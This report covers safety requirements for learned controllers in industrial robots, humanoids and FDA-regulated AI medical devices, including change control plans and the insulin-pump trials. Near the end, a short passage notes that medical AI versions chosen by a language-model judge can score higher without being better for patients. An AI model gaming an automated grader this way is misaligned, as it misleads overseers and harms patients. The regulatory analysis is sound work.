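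*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition moves the separation formula into a binding annex, and its safety functions include monitoring speed limits and limiting stopping time and distance. It requires performance level d or SIL 2 for most robots, but only level b or SIL 1 for small robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second.

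The network doesn't need its own SIL, because the failure rate of the stop comes entirely from conventional parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two contactors that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total, which doesn't include the software that moves the machine, is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, less than a hundredth of the upper limit for SIL 2. A laser scanner would probably fail more often than a button, but its maker can supply the failure rate.

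### What the manufacturer still has to show

The argument fails if the network can influence the safeguard. If the speed monitor gets its readings from the computer that runs the network, and that computer freezes, the monitor may keep receiving an old, low value while the arm accelerates. The monitor needs its own speed measurement and its own way to cut the power. The network must also be unable to change the scanner's settings. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires checksums for these settings and protection against unauthorised changes.

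Two identical monitors would share any software error. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power, where such shared errors are the main concern about simultaneous failures of digital controls. The established defence is to use different designs.

The safeguards must also cover every hazard the network can create. The scanner protects people who walk towards the arm, but the network might open the gripper mid-swing and throw a casting beyond the protected zone. Someone might already be standing behind a machine when the arm restarts, or run faster than 1.6 metres per second. A conventional interlock could keep the gripper closed during fast movements, and a manual reset from a place with a clear view could protect the person behind the machine. But engineers have to identify each hazard first, and the network may move the arm in ways they didn't expect.

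Finally, the manufacturer needs evidence of how often the network triggers the safeguards. Suppose that, because of a design error, the speed monitor fails to act on one demand in 1,000. If the network exceeds the speed limit once a year, the arm will run too fast unchecked about once in 1,000 years. If a retrained network exceeds it once a day, this will happen about every 2.7 years with the same monitor. So a network without a SIL still needs tests and records of its behaviour in use. These only have to establish how often it reaches a limit, which is far easier to measure than a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

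### When the arm stops too often

A safeguard that makes the machine unproductive may not stay in place for long. A worker who has to reset the arm every few minutes has a strong reason to bypass the scanner. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes guidance on preventing this at stations where people load parts by hand. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 75% of German integrators reported that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

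Parma and colleagues measured how much a conventional safeguard can slow a robot arm. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, the arm repeated a task while a recording of a person's movements played nearby. With an external monitor that applied the usual speed formula, the arm completed 41 laps. With a predictive filter inside the motion controller, it completed 789, although it reached only 93% of the points on its path. With a simpler version of the filter, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

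The filter uses a barrier function. Several hundred times a second, it predicts the smallest distance between the person and the arm if the arm started braking immediately, taking the person's acceleration into account. It then subtracts a minimum distance of 0.25 metres to get a margin h, and permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is 9.65 per second. With a margin of half a metre, h may shrink at up to 4.8 metres per second. At 10 centimetres, the limit is just under 1 metre per second, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows down gradually or moves aside, whereas the external monitor often brought it to a halt.

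The guarantee depends on the prediction. In a test on a real arm, the margin became negative when the person moved quickly, and for short periods the arm was still moving towards them. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the productivity gain. The arm in these tests followed a path planned in advance, not one chosen by a network. The same filter could supervise a learned planner, but the planner might reach the limits more often.

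The filter would also be harder to certify than a scanner. It ran in Python on a desktop processor, and in 0.0004% of cycles it failed to find a solution in time, which is about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command. Doing so for 2 milliseconds is probably harmless, but a manufacturer would have to prove that.

Bajrami and colleagues took a more cautious approach in two working factory cells. A larger scanner field lets the arm move faster, but people who are only passing by stop it more often. The researchers used a camera and a neural network to record where people walked over several shifts, then calculated how many stops each possible field would have caused. In one cell they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

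Their network only advises a safety engineer, who checks the proposed field before anyone uses it. A detection error can make the advice worse but does not make the cell less safe, as long as the engineer confirms that the new field meets the separation formula. Even so, the researchers could not recruit test customers beyond the two companies. Both were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

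### When the monitor itself has to recognise people

A laser scanner detects that something has entered the zone but not what it is. This is usually enough, because the arm can stop for everything. Stopping for everything becomes impractical when a delivery vehicle passes every few minutes, or when people work so close to the arm that it would hardly ever move. The monitor then has to distinguish people from objects, and may need a neural network to do it.

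Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested four kinds of network for this purpose. A depth camera located a person while a robot arm tightened screws on an engine block. When the person came close, the arm slowed to a speed at which a collision should not exceed the force and pressure limits for the body part concerned. The arm finished the task in 22.8 seconds with the best network and 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner.

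In Bricher and Müller's tests, up to 305 milliseconds passed before the arm had slowed down with the fastest network, and up to 812 with the slowest. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. The networks did not detect the person at all in certain poses. The tests covered only one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified system.

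The missed poses matter most, because the network now performs a safety function. Its maker would have to show that it misses people rarely enough for SIL 2, which is what made the camera in the second version of the robot arm so difficult to certify. The maker could avoid this by letting the network slow the arm further but never lift a limit set by the scanner. If the network missed someone, the scanner would still provide the same protection as before. But this loses the time saved by running the arm at full speed when the scanner would have slowed it.

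Monitors without a neural network can have the same problem. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed using a thermal camera to distinguish people from delivery vehicles, with a threshold of 24 °C. When the camera detected a vehicle, the robot would leave S_h, the term for a person's movement, out of the separation distance. In the worked example, this reduces the distance at 1 metre per second from 2.19 to 1.31 metres. If the camera mistakes a person for a vehicle, the separation distance is therefore 0.88 metres too short, while the opposite error only delays the robot. The wide-angle camera in the study could not reliably tell a person from an empty scene at 2.5 metres or more.

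### Machines without a safe stop

The Simplex architecture needs a fallback that works. An industrial arm has an excellent one, because cutting the power and applying the brakes holds it still. An insulin pump can also stop, but not for long, so its fallback is weaker. A walking robot has no such fallback, because it falls over when it loses power.

Machinery standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without further control. But a two-legged robot is safe only while its software keeps it balanced. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". If the robot stops too abruptly, it may fall, and if the stop command arrives in the middle of a step, it has to put its foot down first.

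To find the gap, they built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two workstations. The workspace measured about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of it, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless link, and the robot was supposed to stand still and keep its balance.

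Established methods can assess every part of the stop function up to the wireless command. In the Siemens emergency stop, two contactors with a known failure rate then cut the power. The humanoid cell relies instead on the manufacturer's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating and whose failure rate nobody has established. Nobody can therefore calculate an overall failure rate for the cell's complete stop function, however good the light curtain is.

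The stop is also slow. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from the broken beam to standstill, including up to 1.0 second of robot movement. A person can walk 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. The worst case may be longer, because the total appears to include the usual wireless delay of 39 milliseconds rather than the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost. Using the higher figure raises the total to about 1.27 seconds, in which a person can walk just over 2 metres. The robot might also be walking towards the person.

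The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. With only 12 trials, however, the robot could still fall in up to about 22% of such stops, at 95% confidence. The researchers have not yet reported reliability results for tests in which people enter the workspace while the robot walks or handles a cube.

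For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it has to stop, and physically protecting people in case it falls. They also discuss a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced standstill and triggers the stop while that is still possible. This could prevent some falls, but the network would also be a learned component, and its predictions would not provide the failure rate that certification requires.

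## What does the FDA require of AI-enabled and adaptive devices?

Stopping an insulin pump, like stopping a walking robot, is not safe for long, so its manufacturer needs evidence about the learned software itself. In the United States, the FDA reviews that evidence before the pump goes on sale. AI-enabled devices have been on the American market since 1995, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. A vendor's press release, PR Urgent News' *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), reports that the FDA had authorised 1,451 of them by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year. Most current devices use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), so the agency's experience is mainly with fixed models.

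AI-enabled devices take the same three routes to market as other devices. On the 510(k) route, the predicate need not contain AI, according to FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). A learned insulin controller can be compared with a conventional one if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The guidance covers the device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale.

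The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. That month, the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier of priorities.

### What the manufacturer submits

Under the draft, the manufacturer starts the application by describing the device, stating that it uses AI and explaining what the AI contributes to the intended use. The description also covers the device's inputs and outputs, its users and their training, where it is used, and how much it automates compared with current care. For the insulin pump, the manufacturer would list the compatible glucose sensors, explain that the software sets doses without asking the wearer, and identify every setting that a wearer or doctor can change.

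The intended use determines what the remaining evidence has to cover. For a pump that adults will use at home, the manufacturer needs data from adults at home, including people who sleep badly, skip meals or forget to charge the device. To sell the pump for small children too, the manufacturer needs evidence about them.

Developers build a model with training data, choose between candidate models with tuning data, and measure the chosen model's performance with test data. Many AI developers call the second step "validation", but the FDA asks them to avoid this usage in applications. In American device law, validation means objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use.

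The test data must be independent of the training and tuning data. The FDA says they should generally come from several sites that supplied neither. Otherwise a network can score well by learning patterns specific to certain clinics. If one clinic's patients all eat lunch at noon, a dosing network might learn to predict a meal at that time, and a test on more patients from the same clinic would not expose the mistake.

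The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and separate results for important subgroups, usually defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and the equipment that collected the data. Suppose the pump's software correctly predicts 950 of 1,000 episodes of low glucose. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 96%. Among young children, it predicts 38 of 40 episodes, which is also 95%, but the interval runs from about 83% to 99%, so the software might miss one episode in six in that group. Without the interval, a reader might conclude that the software works as well for young children as it does overall.

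The draft does not set a minimum accuracy. Manufacturers choose their performance criteria before the validation study, and reviewers judge whether those criteria are strict enough for the device.

### Risk management and process records

The application should include a risk management file. The FDA refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under the standard, they identify hazards in normal use and when something has failed, estimate the risks, including those from user error, and reduce any that are unacceptable. The agency also recommends AAMI CR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

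CR34971, as quoted in *AI in imaging*, warns that manufacturers lack the experience of AI in use that lets them assess risk in conventional devices, and that the way a model reaches its decisions may be hard to interpret. The pump's maker can therefore follow an orderly risk management procedure, but still lacks failure rates.

In the draft, the FDA pays particular attention to the hazard that users may lack information or misunderstand it. A wearer who does not know that the software performs poorly during illness may trust it while ill. The manufacturer can reduce this risk through the screen, the alarms and the instructions, and should show the FDA what users will see and when.

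The FDA also considers process records. IEC 62304 describes life-cycle processes for medical software, and since 2 February 2026 the FDA's quality system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. How much these records matter depends on the route to market. Under premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a device if its manufacturing does not conform to the quality system rule. For a 510(k), it can generally withhold clearance on that ground only if the failure to conform is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

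### What the FDA asks about how a model works

In the draft, transparency means that people can obtain important information about a device and understand it. The FDA recommends that the labelling cover:

- the model's inputs and the meaning of its output;
- the degree of automation;
- the general methods and architecture behind the model;
- the sources, size and demographic make-up of the data used to develop and test it;
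- performance, overall and by subgroup;
- known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease with few examples in the training data.

A manufacturer can choose to put this on a "model card", a short standard summary. Patients who operate the device or act on its output should get material they can read easily.

A pump wearer would learn from this labelling what data the network was trained on and how well it performed in tests, but not how it calculated a particular dose. Reviewers would get more information, because the draft has a separate section on the model's technical characteristics and development.

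The FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not correspond to any plausible biological mechanism. In response, it asks for representative data, subgroup results and clear communication. For example, a dosing network might learn to give less insulin on Saturdays because most people in the training data exercised then. Test data from shift workers could reveal the error, but data from people with the same weekly routine would not. The labelling would then describe the network's performance accurately without giving the reason for it.

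*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is more optimistic about current devices, arguing that people can examine the decision logic of a fixed algorithm. This is true of a short dosing formula but not of a frozen neural network.

The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly issued ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, which are not strict requirements. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the principle on how well people and the AI perform as a team, under which developers should consider whether people can interpret a model's outputs. A doctor may understand an output such as "reduce the dose by 20%" without knowing why the network recommends it.

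### The legal basis for planned changes

All this evidence applies to one version of the software. A manufacturer normally needs a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval. Retraining a dosing network could easily require a new application.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets manufacturers make changes covered by an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) without a new premarket submission. The device must stay within its intended use, and one that reached the market through a 510(k) must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can also require performance standards for the changes, suitable labelling, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

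With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer can avoid the repeated approvals that a maker of learned safety components can face under the EU Machinery Regulation. But it has to decide in advance what it will change and how it will check that the changes worked.

The agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The current version describes the same three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 text explains each part at length. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current version also includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application.

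### Description of modifications

The first part of the plan lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. For example, "Retrain the network on new data from adults with type 1 diabetes to reduce low glucose at night, with no increase in high glucose" is much closer to what reviewers need than "Improve the algorithm", which would be far too vague.

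Three kinds of change may be suitable. The first improves performance, usually by retraining on new data of the same type. The second changes the device's inputs, for instance by adding support for a new sensor that measures the same signal. The third adapts the device for a particular group within the population for which the FDA has already authorised it. For example, the pump's maker might plan to retrain the network for pregnant women once it has enough data, if the original authorisation included them.

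A plan cannot include a change to the device's intended use. It generally cannot include a change to the indications for use (the condition the device treats and the patients it is for) either, because the FDA finds it difficult to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective. There may be exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the first one. A change that suits a low-risk device may not suit a riskier one, and the FDA encourages makers of life-sustaining devices to discuss their plans with it early.

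### Modification protocol

The second part sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components.

**Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test data away from the developers. It also covers the reference standard, which is the best available way to determine the right answer for each case. For software that reads X-rays, this might be the majority opinion of three radiologists.

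**Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence that patient data have drifted. The manufacturer has to justify any change to the network's architecture.

**Performance evaluation** covers the test design, the measures, the statistical analysis and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device and with the version it would replace. When software drives hardware, the tests must include the hardware. For example, a retrained dosing network might command smaller and more frequent doses than the pump's motor can deliver accurately, and tests on stored glucose records would not reveal this.

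**Update procedures** cover how new versions reach users, what users learn about them, and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA's suggested questions for this component include whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can restore the previous version.

If a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. Otherwise, a company could keep testing until a model passed by chance. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unimproved model 5% of the time. If a company tries 20 unimproved models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same test data is a related problem, because developers gradually learn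 which changes improve results on that data. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they will prevent this, but they can choose the method.

### A patient monitor as a worked example

One hypothetical device in the guidance monitors intensive care patients. Its model analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its PCCP sets two acceptance criteria for the retrained model. The false alarm rate must be significantly lower than the original's, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies detected) must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

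The guidance uses letters in place of numbers, so assume an original sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points. It is not enough for the new model to score above 87% in the test. The lower end of its confidence interval must be above 87%. If the model detects 90% of n independent emergencies, the lower end of the 95% interval is approximately

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n).

With 200 emergencies this is 85.8%, so the model fails even though it scored the same as the original. It would need at least 385 emergencies to pass with that score. A model whose true sensitivity is 90% will score below 90% about half the time, so a manufacturer that wants such a model to have a 90% chance of passing needs about 1,050 emergencies.

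The other criterion can be too easy to meet. Suppose the original device gives 4.0 false alarms per patient per day and the new one gives 3.9. With just over 3,000 patient-days of recordings for each version, that difference is statistically significant if the alarms are independent, but it is too small for nurses to notice. A stricter plan would also set a minimum reduction, such as one quarter.

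The example compares every version with the original device, which keeps small losses from adding up over successive updates. If each version only had to come within 3 points of the version before it, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 75% without any of them failing.

If the retrained model meets both criteria, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without needing to apply to the FDA. In another scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan contains no methods for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new application even though the software may have improved.

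### Impact assessment

In the third part of the plan, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the planned tests control the risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose one planned change to the insulin pump makes the network respond sooner to rising glucose, and another adds a sensor that reports rises sooner. Each may be safe alone, but together they could make the pump deliver too much insulin after a small snack.

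If the manufacturer cannot resolve reviewers' objections to a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The manufacturer would then sell the device with a frozen model and apply separately for significant changes.

### Automatic and local changes

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must state whether people or software will implement each change, how often changes will occur, and whether every device will receive the same change. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, including continuing learning. But it notes that these changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a PCCP is not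 blanket permission for autonomous learning.

Local changes adapt a device to one hospital or one patient. The manufacturer must explain in the plan which local conditions justify them, and the labelling must describe the version the user has. In one example from the guidance, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder at certain sites. The manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, using criteria from the plan, and installs the update only where it applies.

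If an insulin pump kept adapting to its wearer, the changes would be both automatic and local. The manufacturer could not test each wearer's version on a thousand episodes of low glucose. It would have to show either that the learning procedure gives safe results across a large and varied group of wearers, or that every version within set limits is safe. For example, conventional code might prevent the adapted network from commanding a dose more than 10% above that of the authorised version. The manufacturer would then need evidence that doses 10% higher are acceptable, which a clinical study could provide.

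The guidance offers little help with such a device. In all six of its examples, the manufacturer develops and tests the new version itself, and none of the software delivers treatment on its own. The ventilator software comes closest, but a healthcare provider enters the settings.

### When a change still needs a new application

The manufacturer first checks whether the plan lists the change, and then whether it followed the protocol in making it. If both are true, no application is necessary. If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules for device modifications apply. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new application. The guidance's examples show where the FDA draws the line:

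| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity maintained | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for certain patients at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
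| Ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding tube software | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy maintained | A new patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

The ventilator case is the strictest. The manufacturer made exactly the change it had planned but could not use the planned reference standard, the method of establishing the right answers. The acceptance criteria mean much less if the manufacturer can choose a new reference standard after seeing the data.

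Manufacturers generally also have to submit an application to change the plan itself. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized or take the company to court.

Section 515C also prevents competitors from relying on changes that the FDA has never reviewed. If a predicate has a PCCP, a manufacturer must compare its new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

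### A plan in use

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have updated it under a PCCP. The FDA authorised the plan with the original device through a De Novo request. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. In subgroups, it could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a set margin. No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets.

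The subgroup condition adds protection by comparing the update with the previous version. If the original device comfortably exceeded its targets, an update could be noticeably less accurate and still meet them, and the comparison makes it harder for such an update to pass. But Fibresolve gives doctors information for a diagnosis, which they can weigh against other findings before treatment. A dosing network's error reaches the patient within minutes, so a plan that works for Fibresolve is only weak support for a similar plan for an insulin pump.

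Outsiders may find it hard to check later updates. The manufacturer must produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own quality records. If the manufacturer later applies for another change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made and does not intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

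### Generative AI and automated judges

On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. The FDA had authorised no such device when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* appeared in April. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the proposal attracted more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

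The paper proposes grading devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful devices. An automated insulin pump would score high on both measures. The proposal does not cover a pump whose network only predicts glucose and sets doses, but the same measures would suit it well.

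Another question in the discussion paper is how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine. Makers of learned controllers face this problem whenever a safety monitor is a neural network, as with the person-detecting camera beside the robot arm.

A similar problem arises when developers use a language model as a judge to grade a medical AI's outputs, then choose the next version based on the grades. The new version can score higher without being better for patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the PCCP guidance requires a justified reference standard but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The discussion paper would extend the rules on independent human adjudicators to language models, but does not specify what evidence is needed for a change selected using a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes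 that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of every change selected this way under a PCCP. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this is feasible, and that several of its claims about the risks rest mainly on preprints.

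## What evidence got automated insulin dosing authorised?

The FDA has authorised several systems that set insulin doses automatically, at home and overnight, although an overdose can kill. Their makers relied on clinical trials, hazard analysis, dose limits and follow-up after sale. The marketed systems described here use control rules that engineers wrote, sometimes with parameters that adapt to the wearer. Trained neural networks have so far dosed insulin only in small trials.

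### How the loop works

Every five minutes, the algorithm reads the glucose sensor, chooses a dose and commands the pump to deliver it. Later readings show the effect slowly, because injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. It works for several hours and cannot be removed, so if glucose falls too fast, the system can only stop delivering insulin and warn the wearer to eat sugar.

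Many algorithms deal with the delay through model-predictive control. They use a mathematical model of the wearer's metabolism to predict glucose under different sequences of doses. A typical version chooses the doses u₁, u₂ and so on that minimise

Σ (gₖ − g*)² + λ Σ (uₖ − u_b)², with 0 ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max.

Here gₖ is the predicted glucose at step k, g* is the target, u_b is the usual background dose, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalises doses that differ from u_b. The pump delivers only the first dose, and the algorithm recalculates after the next reading. Engineers write the model and the formula, so a reviewer can inspect both.

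| System | How it chooses doses | What changes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, from Tandem | Conventional prediction of glucose 30 minutes ahead | Settings that the wearer or doctor enters |
| Omnipod 5, from Insulet | Model-predictive control | The software's estimate of daily insulin need |
| iLet, from Beta Bionics | Three adaptive controllers, for background, correction and meal doses | All three controllers, continually |
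| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, experimental | A network trained to copy model-predictive control | Nothing, because the model is frozen |

*Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the algorithm in adults with type 1 diabetes. The iLet comes closest to continuing to learn in use. It starts from the wearer's body weight alone and then adjusts its dosing to that person. The clearance summary from FDA (2023) describes this as "lifelong adaptive learning" and treats it as part of the device, not as a series of changes to it. The FDA therefore cleared the method of adaptation, which the maker had tested across many people, and did not review each wearer's version.

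### The FDA's special controls

Tandem submitted a De Novo request for Control-IQ in July 2019, and the FDA granted it that December. New types of device start in class III, but the FDA moved this type to class II and set "special controls" that every such device must meet. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added these controls to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, as Insulet did for the Omnipod 5 software, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The iLet's predicate was Control-IQ, which does not adapt in the same way.

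Under the special controls, the manufacturer must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended wearers and realistic use, plus data on rare adverse events after sale if the FDA considers this necessary;
- a study showing that wearers can operate the device safely;
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a safeguard and shows that the safeguards work in the final design;
- tests showing that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump drops out and returns;
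- a log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections;
- labelling that reports the severe lows and other serious events in the clinical study.

The controller may normally work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use.

The rule sets no failure rate, minimum trial size or glucose target, and repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". It does not restrict the type of algorithm. Developers must trace each hazard to its safeguards, which could be easier for a neural network than tracing requirements to individual pieces of software, as IEC 61508 requires. The FDA lists hidden software flaws among the risks and requires testing and verified safeguards to address them.

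### The closed-loop guidance and IEC 60601-1-10

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing such controllers, or an equivalent method.

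Under the standard, engineers specify how the whole loop, including the patient, should respond. They state how quickly the controlled variable should reach its target, how far it may overshoot, how long it may take to settle and how far it may then stray. They also list disturbances and show that the controller copes with them. For an insulin pump, these include meals, exercise, illness and a sensor that reads too high. Other clauses cover fallback modes, alarms, data logs and instructions for wearers. Engineers can run all these tests on a neural network because the tests measure its effect on glucose rather than its internal structure.

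The guidance offers no specific advice on machine learning and encourages manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency early. It asks them to describe the model's architecture, the training process and how the data represent the intended patients. It also accepts mathematical analysis in an application, such as a calculation of how much extra delay a controller can tolerate before glucose starts to oscillate. The manufacturer must explain why the method applies and what its simplifying assumptions leave out. Standard calculations of this kind suit linear processes, so a neural network would need other methods.

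### Virtual patients

Developers can't try every dangerous combination of meal, exercise and sensor error on people, so they use simulators. The best known comes from the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova. Its equations describe how the gut absorbs a meal, how insulin spreads from under the skin and how glucose moves between blood and tissue. It has 300 virtual people (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with their own parameter values. In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin algorithms, so developers could go from simulation to small human studies, which were still needed.

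Under FDA's 2023 guidance, tests on a computer model can supplement or replace animal or clinical studies if the manufacturer shows that the model is credible for that use. The manufacturer should compare the model's predictions with independent data and examine how uncertainty in the parameters affects the result. FDA expects that developers will generally design the controller with one patient model and evaluate it with another. This separation is especially important for a neural network, because a high score on the simulator it was trained on may only show that it has learned that simulator's quirks.

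Simulation also covers only the failures built into it. In the trials of both Control-IQ and the iLet, the cases of diabetic ketoacidosis followed failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids that occurs when the body lacks insulin. A simulation that modelled only metabolism would not have produced these failures.

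### The Control-IQ trial

The FDA's decision memorandum, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics (2019), describes a six-month trial with 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven American clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 112 people to use Control-IQ and 56 to use the same sensor with a pump that did not automate doses.

| | Control-IQ | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61% before, 71% during the trial | 59% before, 59% during the trial |
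| Time below 54 mg/dL during the trial | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months | 7.40% before, 7.06% after | 7.40% before, 7.39% after |
| Severe low-glucose events | None | None |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | None |

The 12-percentage-point difference in time in range equals almost three hours a day. But the FDA pointed out that time in range is not a validated substitute for clinical outcomes.

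Two software faults each led to a suspension of the trial. One wrongly stopped background insulin and wrongly gave correction doses, so several participants received too much insulin, though nobody reported harm. The other left a dose request incomplete, and about 45 people went without insulin they should have received. One of them developed raised ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis. Tandem patched both faults and the trial continued. Both faults were in conventional software and had not been found in the checks before the trial. With a neural network, the surrounding code could still be patched in a similar way, but retraining the network to correct a fault in it would make the earlier results weaker evidence about the new version.

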